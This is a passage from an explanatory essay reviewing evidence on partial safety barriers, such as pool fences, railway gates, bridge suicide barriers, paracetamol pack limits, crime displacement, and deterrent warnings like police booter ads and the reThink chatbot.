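The estimates of how well fences work are also old. Rhodes, Nguyen and Shenoi (2026), in *Cost-benefit analysis of universal pool fencing for Texas households with young children*, note that the most recent US study dates from 1998. They used this formula to predict what would happen if every Texas household with a pool and young children had a four-sided fence:

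drownings prevented = D × [1 − (1/R) ÷ ((1 − c) + c/R)]

Here D is the current number of drownings, fatal and non-fatal (264 a year), c is the share of pools that already have a proper fence (38%), and R is how many times riskier an unfenced pool is. With the paper's main estimate of R, 4.1, fences would prevent 174 drownings a year, and with its lowest, 2.0, they would prevent about 101. Fences look worthwhile either way, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on research from the 1990s.

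### Child-resistant packaging

A child-resistant cap stops small children from opening a medicine bottle, but most adults can open it with a little effort. The United States began requiring such packaging for oral prescription drugs in 1974. *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) examined the rate at which children under five died after accidentally swallowing these drugs from 1964 to 1992. It used a regression model to estimate how much of the change in that rate after 1974 was due to the packaging.

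Child deaths were 45% lower than the model projected they would have been without the requirement, or about 460 fewer over the period, according to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*. That is roughly 24 a year. The long run of data is a strength, but the whole country adopted the packaging under the same rules, so Rodgers had no comparison group without it. His estimate therefore depends on how well the model separates the effect of the caps from everything else that made children safer over those two decades.

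Rodgers cautioned that child-resistant does not mean child-proof. As with pool gates, adults often undo the protection. In one set of poisonings described by the CDC, the US public health agency, someone had failed to re-secure the cap properly in 18% of cases and had moved the medicine to a different container in 25%. The cap still requires less of a parent than a warning label, which works only if the parent remembers to put the bottle out of reach. A properly closed cap keeps working when the bottle is left on the kitchen table. The cap does almost nothing to stop an adult who wants the contents.

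### Gates at railway crossings

Railway crossings are a better test of barriers against people who know the rule, because drivers can usually get past an ordinary gate. The gate blocks only the lane that leads onto the tracks, so a driver can go round it in the opposite lane. Adding flashing lights and automatic gates to crossings that have only signs still reduces collisions by an estimated 83%, according to *Automatic gates*, from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator.

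Engineers have two main ways to close this gap. They can divide the lanes with a kerb or a row of upright markers, so that drivers can't cross to the other side of the road, or they can install four-quadrant gates, which block the exit lanes as well as the entry lanes. The table gives estimates from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Appendix A to Part 222* (2016) of how much each measure reduces collisions at a crossing that already has ordinary gates.

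| Measure | Expected reduction in collisions |
|---|---|
| Upright markers between the lanes | 75% |
| Four-quadrant gates that detect vehicles on the tracks | 77% |
| Central kerb that cars can't easily drive over | 80% |
| Four-quadrant gates without vehicle detection | 82% |
| Four-quadrant gates with a divider at least 60 feet (18 metres) long | 92% |
| Permanent closure of the crossing | 100% |

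If a group of crossings with only signs would have 100 collisions, ordinary gates would cut this to 17, and adding a central kerb would cut it to about 3. Four-quadrant gates with a long divider would leave between 1 and 2. These figures assume the percentages can simply be combined. The agency uses the ratings to decide whether a town has done enough for trains to stop routinely sounding their horns there, and it says it may revise them as better data come in. The ratings are planning estimates, not the results of a controlled experiment.

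Even so, the pattern is good evidence of who gets past an ordinary gate. Unaware and careless drivers stop when they see an arm across their lane. Most of those who drive round it are presumably tempted by an easy way to save a few minutes. Few seem determined enough to damage their car, because a kerb wouldn't stop a driver willing to do that, and the agency expects kerbs to prevent four-fifths of the remaining collisions.

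Some drivers do adapt. Four-quadrant gates with vehicle detection keep the exit gates up while a car is on the tracks so that it can get out. The Federal Railroad Administration rates them below gates without detection because drivers may learn to go through while an exit gate is up, and others may copy them. But the agency's *Four quadrant gates* warns that without detection, a car can get trapped between the gates. Designers therefore have to choose between a small opening that rule-breakers can exploit and a complete barrier that may endanger someone who made an honest mistake. The agency recommends studying each site before deciding. It also notes that drivers are less likely to obey when the warning lasts too long, so a barrier that causes needless delay can tempt drivers who would otherwise wait.

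### Do protected people take more risks?

Critics of safety measures argue that people who feel safer behave more dangerously, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Researchers call this risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he concluded that drivers had responded to seat belts and other equipment newly required by US law by taking more risks. Robertson's summary of the claim, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), was that more deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

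Other researchers soon found much smaller effects. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset.

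In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav later tested more directly whether seat belts make drivers careless. If belts do, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise, because a driver's belt doesn't protect them. The researchers compared US states from 1983 to 1997, a period when nearly all of them adopted seat belt laws, at different times. Deaths among car occupants fell as belt use rose, but deaths among people outside cars showed no statistically significant change.

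Cohen and Einav also explained why some earlier studies had found the opposite. People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. To avoid this problem, they studied changes in belt use caused by new laws. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the 5,536 the government had expected. Belts may therefore save fewer lives than officials hoped, but the deaths outside cars provide little evidence that reckless driving explains the shortfall.

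Peltzman has since called his 1975 research "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He stands by the theory that people respond to safety rules and says the remaining debate is about how much they respond in each case.

Risk compensation may be large among people who are already pushing their limits. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers can use added safety to go faster, and they have strong reasons to do so.

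Evidence on whether protection makes ordinary people take more risks is mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, though nobody was cycling and the helmet gave them no protection. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis which found that helmets had reduced cyclists' injuries on real roads, with limited evidence of any harm.

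The more effective a barrier is, the more risk people would have to take to cancel its benefit. If it cuts the chance of injury per exposure by a share e, they would have to expose themselves 1/(1 − e) times as often. For a 73% cut, that is 3.7 times as often. The studies of pool fences counted children who drowned or nearly drowned, so their results already include the effect of any drop in supervision by parents with fences.

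Extra risk-taking can cancel out weak protection more easily than strong protection. If padding the concrete at Maho made each turn at the fence 20% less likely to injure someone but also encouraged 25% more people to hold on, there would be as many injuries as before. The people at the fence have come for the thrill, so they may have more in common with racing drivers than with commuters. It is therefore worth counting how many people hold the fence before and after any padding goes in. The objection is weaker for a blast deflector, which would leave far less jet blast for visitors to stand in if they wanted to take more risk.

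## Do people who are stopped simply go elsewhere?

Critics of partial barriers often object that adults who are stopped go elsewhere. A toddler who can't open one pool gate won't look for another pool, but an adult could. Researchers call a stopped person's move to another place, time, method or provider displacement. The strongest form of the objection is that a determined person wants a result and cares little where or how they get it, so closing one route moves the harm without reducing it. Closing the route could even increase the harm by sending people to a place with no patrol and nobody trained to help.

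### Counting the harm that moves

A fall in harm at the protected site can't answer this objection, because harm there would fall just as far if everyone had moved next door. What matters is the total:

net benefit = harm prevented at the site − harm moved elsewhere + harm prevented nearby

The last term covers the opposite of displacement, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. If thieves hear that one car park has new cameras but don't know which, they may avoid the neighbouring car parks too.

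Suppose a barrier prevents 10 injuries a year at one site, but 3 of them happen elsewhere instead, and extra caution prevents 1 more at a neighbouring site. The net benefit is 8 injuries prevented a year. The strongest form of the objection that people simply go elsewhere implies that all 10 injuries would move.

Researchers can rarely measure the last two terms separately. In this example they would see only that injuries elsewhere rose by 2. If harm elsewhere doesn't change, either nothing moved or the two effects cancelled out, and the net benefit is the same either way. The formula also counts every harm equally, even though a burglar who turns to shoplifting does less damage than before.

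### Barriers on bridges

Suicide is a hard test for a partial barrier because few intentions seem stronger. A 1978 study followed up on 515 people whom others had restrained from jumping off San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge between 1937, when it opened, and 1971. More than nine in ten were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence that people stopped in such a crisis don't always find another way, but the evidence for barriers is weaker because another person had stepped in, and that attention and any later care may have helped.

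Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues measured displacement more directly in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, which pooled nine studies of barriers, safety nets and road closures. Suicides at the protected sites fell by 86%, while suicides by jumping at other sites in the same cities rose by 44%. These percentages can't be compared directly because they start from different totals. In the cities with counts for both, the raw figures imply about 2.9 fewer deaths a year at the protected site and 0.8 more elsewhere, a net reduction of about 2.1. Roughly a quarter of the deaths prevented at the protected site may therefore have occurred elsewhere instead. After adjusting for differences between the studies, the researchers estimated that suicides by jumping fell by 28% overall (95% confidence interval 13% to 40%).

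These studies could not follow people who left the area or turned to another method. Only two of the nine looked at suicides of every kind, and both found small decreases.

*Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention*, a later analysis that pooled more studies, found less displacement. It estimated that deaths at nearby sites rose by 1%, with a range from a 15% fall to a 20% rise. Even a 20% rise would have offset only about a fifth of the deaths prevented in the cities that Pirkis and colleagues examined. Barriers reduced deaths at bridges by 84%. The estimated reduction at cliffs was 28%, which could be due to chance. The effect may be smaller there because cliffs are harder to enclose.

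One of the most favourable results comes from Melbourne, where workers finished a barrier on the West Gate Bridge in 2011. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found that suicides by jumping across the whole state of Victoria were then 65% below the expected level. A statewide count would include people who had jumped from another site in Victoria instead. But the expected level was projected from earlier trends, and jumping's share of all suicides fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%. The 65% figure probably depends heavily on that projection, so the evidence for a decrease is more convincing than the estimate of its size.

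### The Golden Gate net

The Golden Gate Bridge had no physical barrier of this kind until workers completed a steel net beneath its walkways in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues compared monthly suicide figures from 2000 onwards in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (2025). The bridge had 2.48 suicides a month before installation began and 0.67 a month in the first year with the complete net, a fall of 73% (95% confidence interval 46% to 87%).

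Deaths fell further in the second year. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* that the number of deaths, which had usually been around 30 a year until the net went up, was down to four in 2025, and that nobody died there from June to December. The Spokesman-Review reported one more death early in 2026.

Staff and volunteers at the bridge also step in when they see someone in crisis. They did so about 14 times a month while workers were installing the net and 11 times a month in 2024. In 2025, someone seemed to be considering suicide in 94 incidents, or about 8 a month, according to KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*. The counts may not use the same definition, but they suggest that fewer people in crisis are coming to the bridge. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*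 also reports fewer people at risk on a bridge in South Korea after a barrier went up, along with a 74% fall in deaths.

A drop in visits doesn't show whether those people got through the crisis somewhere safe or went to another site. Shin and colleagues had data only for the bridge, so they could not tell. Their result shows that a net can prevent most deaths at a site even if someone could still get past it, but the evidence on displacement has to come from other cities.

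The net cost about $224 million, and other places may soon copy it. Maxwell reports that in September 2026 two US senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill to fund barriers at bridges, stations and other structures, along with research into which measures work best. That research would be more useful if researchers counted deaths across whole regions.

### Toronto's two answers

Toronto completed a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. Sinyor and Levitt's *Effect of a Barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on Suicide Rates* (2010) found that suicides at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to none. But the city's total for suicides by jumping barely changed, from 56.4 a year before the barrier to 56.6 in the four years after it, according to a press report reposted on SkyriseCities (2024). Deaths at other bridges rose by more than chance would easily explain. This is close to what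 we would expect if people stopped at the viaduct had gone elsewhere. Levitt concluded that physical barriers alone were not enough to deter people who intended to die this way, according to *Physical barriers on bridges may not decrease overall suicide rates*, a statement from Sunnybrook, the hospital where he worked.

Seven years later, the same group reached a different conclusion. *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) used coroners' records of 5,403 suicides to compare the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after it. The table gives the figures, adjusted for population growth.

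| Suicides in Toronto | Before (a year) | After (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| All jumping | 57.0 | 51.3 |
| All other methods | 190.8 | 160.4 |

Deaths at other bridges were barely higher than before. The rise found in the earlier study was temporary. At the most similar bridge nearby, deaths went up during construction and for two years afterwards, then fell back to their old level. The earlier study stopped after four years, so those unusual years had a large effect on its results.

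Sinyor and colleagues think news coverage was partly responsible for the temporary rise. Between 1998 and 2003, major publications carried 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct. Nearly half mentioned the barrier's cost, and a quarter were negative about the barrier, some of them suggesting that people would find another way. Years with more articles about the viaduct tended to precede years with more suicides at bridges and fewer at buildings, but the total for jumping showed no significant link. The coverage may therefore have influenced where people died more than how many died.

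Chance could also hide most of the barrier's effect in four years of data, even if nobody went elsewhere. If a city averages 57 deaths a year and they vary at random, a four-year average will typically miss the true figure by about 4 a year (√(57 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.8), and occasionally by 8. The barrier could reduce the total by at most 9 a year. With 11 years of data, the typical error falls to about 2.3.

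The longer study is also inconclusive. Total suicides by jumping fell by 5.7 a year, or 10%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Suicides by other methods fell by 16% over the same period, so something else was reducing suicide in Toronto. If jumping at all the unprotected sites had also fallen by 16%, there would have been about 40 deaths a year at those sites instead of 51. A sceptic could count the extra 11 as displacement, which would cancel the barrier's benefit.

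However, displaced deaths would most likely show up at bridges within walking distance, and deaths at those bridges fell from 6.3 to 5.0 a year. This decline may also be due to chance, but it makes large-scale displacement less plausible. Most likely, the barrier saved lives and the 2010 result came too early to show it.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the UK reduced the number of paracetamol tablets that shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. The barrier was almost entirely inconvenience, because the drug stayed on sale and a buyer could go to another shop.

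Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the pack-size limits to 154 a year in the six years after. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* compared the fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the limits had caused it. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, said it would be understandable if readers found that conclusion puzzling.

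Later research has been more favourable. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* credits the limits with a 61% reduction in deaths and liver transplants combined between 1998 and 2009, but this figure does not show how much deaths alone fell. However, *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports that the benefits seen in England and Wales did not appear in Scotland, which had the same limits.

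If the limits on pack size did save lives, it was probably because people had fewer tablets at home when a crisis came. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that, in interviews, most people treated in hospital said they had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand, and many had taken tablets they already had. A trip to another shop is a small obstacle to someone planning weeks ahead but a much larger one to someone in a crisis that may soon pass.

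Even with the limits, hospitals in England still see an estimated 50,000 overdoses a year involving paracetamol alone. In Ireland, which set its limits a quarter lower than the UK's and allowed only one pack per purchase, calls to the national poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller in the first two years. Part of the benefit may therefore be that overdoses do less harm. Australia introduced pack limits in February 2025, too recently for a full evaluation, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*.

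### Why delay can work against a strong intention

The displacement objection holds only if the intention to act lasts, and even a strong intention can pass within hours. The delay a barrier causes may therefore help most when someone is ambivalent or acting on impulse, as Pirkis and colleagues note.

A simple model shows how much the duration matters. Let the half-life of an intention be the time it takes for half of the people who hold it to give it up. After a delay, the share who still hold it is:

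share remaining = 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

If the desire to act has a half-life of one hour, one person in eight (12.5%) still has it after a three-hour delay. If the half-life is six months, more than 99.9% still have it after the same delay. The desire lasts longer in the second group but need not be more intense.

Real intentions don't fade at a steady rate, and the model leaves out people whose crises return. For them, a barrier has to work more than once, and treatment may matter more than any barrier.

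The delay also has to be long enough. If intentions have a half-life of one hour, an obstacle that delays people by five minutes leaves 94% of them still intending to act. In 2019 California spent $420,000 on a strip of spikes along the San Diego-Coronado Bridge. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* compared the bridge with the surrounding county over the next two years and found no effect on the suicide rate. *Coastal Commission OKs suicide barrier for Coronado Bridge* (Murga, 2026) reports that the state's coastal commission approved a $145 million full barrier for the same bridge in June 2026, which the state expects to have ready by 2028. A token obstacle can therefore fail even where intentions are often brief, and its failure is weak evidence about how well a substantial one would work.

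### Does crime move?

Crime is a different test because some offenders want the proceeds as much next week as they do today. A thief who finds a car locked still needs money and can try another car.

Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit in particular places, for example through better locks or street lighting. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures that allowed some check for displacement. Across 574 observations in these evaluations, it found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

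The 26% is the share of checks that found some sign of displacement, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, says that displaced crime is usually less than the crime prevented. It also notes that reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and advises treating the numbers as a general guide.

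An evaluation can also miss displacement to places or crimes it doesn't measure. It may count burglaries in the surrounding streets but not on the other side of the city, and it may leave out fraud committed by people who used to burgle. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* partly addresses the problem of distance by reviewing 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas, and it also found that displacement was not common. An offender has to travel further to escape a measure that covers a whole district, so this result may not apply to a measure covering a single street.

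A low average rate of displacement can also hide what determined offenders do. Suppose 100 people would steal from a car park, 80 of them tempted because it is easy and 20 determined to steal something that day. New locks stop 60 of the tempted and 15 of the determined. The 60 give up, while the 15 all steal from another car park. An evaluator who could trace everyone would find that only 20% of the prevented thefts had moved, even though every determined thief whom the locks stopped had stolen elsewhere. The locks would still be worth having in a town worried about the number of thefts, but they would be far less reassuring if one theft by a determined thief could do most of the harm.

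### When displacement is large

The half-life model can be extended to show when displacement is likely to be large. A stopped person moves only if an available alternative would satisfy them and they still want to act by the time they find it:

share displaced = share with an acceptable substitute × 2^(−search time ÷ half-life)

Search time here includes finding the alternative, reaching it and learning to use it. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

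| Case | Share with a substitute | Search time | Half-life | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impulse, distant substitute | 50% | 3 hours | 1 hour | 6% |
| Brief impulse, substitute at hand | 100% | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 94% |
| Lasting plan, many substitutes | 100% | 1 week | 6 months | 97% |
| Lasting plan, few substitutes | 10% | 1 week | 6 months | 10% |

Displacement is largest when people have a close substitute and their intention lasts long enough for them to find it. Someone who plans for months but has no acceptable alternative stays stopped. Even a brief intention can be enough when an alternative is quick to find, as it may be for a person who can switch to a less protected AI model in a minute.

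Whether people will accept a substitute depends on what they want. People in a crisis often have a particular place in mind, so another bridge may not do. That would help explain why deaths near the Toronto viaduct did not stay high. A thief who wants cash is likely to find one unlocked car about as good as another.

Authorities can change which alternatives people have and know about more easily than they can change a person's intention. When the UK limited paracetamol pack sizes, it set the same kind of limit on a similar painkiller to discourage people from switching. A nationwide rule also leaves buyers with fewer easy alternatives than one shop's own policy would. Publicity can make switching easier if it reveals which sites are unprotected.

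## Do warnings deter people who mean to break the rules?

A warning can deter some people who intend to break a rule, even though it doesn't block them. It does this by changing what they believe about the law or their chances of getting caught. In two field experiments, the more effective warnings deterred roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have gone ahead. The other two-thirds probably included most of the determined people.

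### How a threat deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people considering a crime weigh it up like any other risky choice. In the simplest version of his model, a person breaks a rule if:

gain > perceived chance of getting caught × cost of the penalty

Suppose someone would gain $50 by breaking a rule, and the fine is $1,000. If they put the chance of getting caught at 2%, the expected penalty is $20 and they go ahead. A warning that raises their estimate to 10% raises the expected penalty to $100, which deters them without more policing or a larger fine. A fuller model would also count the effort and money the offence takes.

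In this model, certainty and severity are interchangeable, so a 1% chance of ten years in prison deters as much as a 10% chance of one year. Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of certainty and severity constant to compare what each contributes.

People don't seem to treat the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as a far more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin later refined this point in *Deterrence*, writing that the certainty of apprehension matters, not the severity of what follows. One plausible reason is that people who expect to get away with an offence give any penalty almost no weight, so increasing it hardly affects their decision.

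A sign that makes people believe someone is watching should therefore deter more than a sign that threatens a long sentence. But experienced offenders think they are less likely to be punished than novices and people who have never offended do, Nagin writes in passages quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022). He adds that people adjust their estimates according to whether they have been caught before. Someone who has offended 50 times without being caught has better evidence about the risk than a warning can offer.

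### Intruders who had already broken in

Computer intruders are a hard test for a warning because they have usually broken the law before they see it. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with computers that the researchers set up purely for people to attack. Once an intruder got in, some of the computers displayed a warning banner and the others did not. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

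The banner appeared only after a break-in, so it couldn't prevent that entry. It shortened intrusions but didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to lower their risk.

The banner had less effect on the duration of repeated intrusions when the computer had a lot of bandwidth. A fast connection is worth more to an intruder who wants to send spam or attack other computers. Becker's model would predict this, since it takes a larger expected penalty to outweigh a larger gain.

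Shorter intrusions may not mean less damage, because an intruder who needs two minutes to copy a file can do it in a five-minute intrusion as well as a ten-minute one. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises a follow-up study by Maimon's group in which a banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions.

### Visitors to a decoy website

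People who have not yet acted can still easily change their minds. To study them, researchers in Australia built GetFit, a working bodybuilding website with articles on diet and exercise. It carried fake advertisements for sites that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime prevention programmes. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* explains that the researchers used this material as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material.

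In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues randomly assigned 419 people who tried to reach the advertised pornography site to one of five groups. A control group of 100 went straight to the site's landing page. The others first saw one of four warnings: that such pornography could harm viewers, that it could harm the people in it, that police can trace a computer's IP address, or that the material might be illegal.

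In the control group, which saw no warning, 27% of people turned back, compared with 38% to 52% in the warned groups. The two messages about the law worked best. About 49% of people turned back after the message about tracing and 52% after the one about illegality (odds 2.64 and 2.99 times as high as with no warning), but this difference is too small to show that one message was better than the other. The weakest warning was one of the two about harm. It was followed by 11 percentage points more people turning back than in the control group, which could be due to chance with groups this small.

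These figures can make the warnings look more effective than they were, because some people would have left anyway. Without a warning, 73 of every 100 people tried to enter, compared with about 48 of every 100 who saw the message about illegality. The message therefore stopped about 25 of the 73, or roughly a third.

A second experiment found a similar effect with a site that asked for something clearly worse. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* tested 528 men aged 18 to 32 with a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some of the men saw a warning, either as text or as text with an animation, that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who also saw the animation.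 The two versions thus stopped 28% and 37% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter.

Both experiments assigned visitors at random, so they are the best evidence that a warning can deter people from entering. But they tested people who were tempted. The visitors to GetFit had come to a bodybuilding site and clicked on an advertisement, which takes far less commitment than hunting for illegal images. The experiments measured attempts to enter, so they can't show whether people who turned back returned later or found something similar elsewhere.

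### Police advertisements for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Illegal services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of the targets are people playing online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google search advertisements aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters. The advertisements warned them that these attacks are illegal.

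Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used a network of decoy computers to track attacks. They scaled the weekly numbers of attacks on UK and US targets so that each equalled 100 in June 2016, then compared the trends. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the advertisements were running, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on UK targets stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again.

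This was not a randomised trial, and other events could also have affected the number of attacks. On 19 December 2017, shortly before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a large booter. Attacks on the UK fell by an estimated 20% after the sentence, but only for three weeks, so the sentence can't explain why attacks did not grow for more than six months. The researchers also had to count attacks by the victim's country because they couldn't see where the attackers were. They argue that most attackers choose targets in their own country. If they are right, the advertisements are the most likely explanation for the flat trend, although one campaign in one country is limited evidence.

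Tougher action had mixed results. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced three arrests. For the next ten weeks, attacks worldwide were about 32% below the expected level. The seizures threatened customers and also forced them to find another working service.

Booter users widely believed that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements undermined this belief among newcomers, and doubt that they worked by making people more afraid of getting caught. If they are right, the advertisements were more like a sign for people unaware of a danger than a threat to people who had accepted the risk. The decoy experiment also fits this explanation, since just telling visitors that the material might be illegal worked at least as well as telling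 them that police could trace them.

### Who carries on?

The largest dataset on people who ignore warnings comes from the pornography website Pornhub. From February 2021, UK visitors who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal. The warning directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot that offered the same help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pornhub had shown the warning at least 4.4 million times by the end of August 2023.

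Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. The evaluators suggest that the warning made these people stop searching for abuse material. It probably did stop some of them, but the evaluators had no data from before the warning was introduced. Even without a warning, many people might have made one such search, by mistake or out of curiosity, and moved on.

The evaluation's counts are more informative about the people who continued. Rearranging them shows how many sessions triggered another warning after the first, after the second, and so on.

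| Warnings so far | Sessions that reached this number | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |
| 7 | 5,626 | 61% |

The figure in the last column more than triples, whereas it would stay roughly the same if everyone were equally likely to ignore a warning. Each warning seems to deter the less committed people, so determined people make up a growing share of those who remain. People may also get used to the message. Part of the rise is due to session length, because a "session" could last for weeks, and sessions with more warnings were longer and included more searches of every kind.

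Scanlan and colleagues identified 5,637 sessions, about one in 390 of those that triggered a warning, in which the warnings did not appear to affect what people searched for. These people searched a narrower range of terms, and more of their searches triggered a warning. They may account for a much larger share of the harm than of the sessions.

Interviews with arrested offenders in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* point to the same limitation. Fourteen of them, a majority, said they had never come across a warning online. Those who had seen one closed the page, went back or ignored it. "I carried on," one said. Like the videos from Maho, these interviews leave out the people whom a warning stopped.

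### Did the chatbot help?

The chatbot provides a slightly better test than the original warning, because Pornhub switched it on and later off again. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, about 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot running as well, the figure was 80. In July 2023, with the chatbot off for four weeks, it was 88. We would expect this rise if the chatbot had been deterring people. But the site had also changed the warning's wording twice in the preceding two months, and comparing three Julys can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other changes.

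The trial also aimed to get people to seek help, but very few did so directly. The chatbot was displayed about 2.8 million times, and 1,656 people asked for more information while 490 clicked through to the Stop It Now website, or about one click-through for every 5,700 displays. The helpline identified 68 calls or chats that probably came from the trial. Some of these people wanted help to change their behaviour, while others only wanted to know how to remove the warning.

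Those numbers look better from the charity's side, because the chatbot supplied around a fifth of the new visitors to its UK help page. Showing an automated message again costs very little, so even a tiny response rate can be worthwhile if some respondents would otherwise have abused a child or viewed more images of abuse.

Most people who saw the warning stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos. The evaluators could not tell whether some later looked for abuse material on other sites or on the dark web.

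### Does the effect fade if the penalty never comes?

Becker's model suggests that an empty threat should wear out, because people revise their estimate of the risk each time nothing happens. A simple learning rule shows how quickly this might occur. Suppose a newcomer believes the chance of getting caught is 20%, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen one offender in five caught. Their estimate then becomes:

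perceived chance = 1 ÷ (5 + number of unpunished offences they know of)

After 5 unpunished offences, the offender's estimate of the chance of being fined has halved to 10%. After 15, it is 5%, so the expected loss from a $1,000 fine is $50, which no longer outweighs a gain of $50.

People who obey the warning never learn from their own experience that the threat was empty. Its deterrent effect should therefore fade fastest among those who ignored it the first time and people who hear from them. Many booter customers talked constantly on online forums, and in a group like that, one person's lucky escapes can change everyone's estimate of the risk.

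Evidence for this kind of fading is indirect. Scanlan and colleagues report that reThink's impact diminished, most noticeably after its first three months. But the clear decline was in the number of people who asked the chatbot for information. Searches for abuse material did not return to their earlier level, and a smaller share of searches triggered a warning in March 2023 than in the chatbot's first month a year before. The evaluators think many of the people seeing the message had already seen it, and recommend changing its appearance and wording from time to time. New wording may regain people's attention, but it won't make the warning credible to someone who has ignored it many times without hearing from the police.

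The UK advertisements seem to have kept working for as long as they ran. One reason may be that people who search for "booter" are often new to the subject, so the audience kept changing and few people had time to learn that the risk was low. Growth resumed after the campaign ended, which also suggests that each new group of teenagers needs to be warned.

An authority can also make its threat more credible by raising both the real and the perceived chance of getting caught. The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites* reports that the agency later set up fake booter websites and collected the details of people who registered on them. By announcing this, the agency gave every customer a reason to suspect that the next site might belong to the police, and a customer can't easily check which sites are safe.

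Some of the market still survives. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a later worldwide operation against booters. Members of the team concluded in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* that police probably can't eliminate these services for good. They would consider it a success if booters became a niche service for more committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers and gamers. That aim is sensible as long as casual users do most of the damage.

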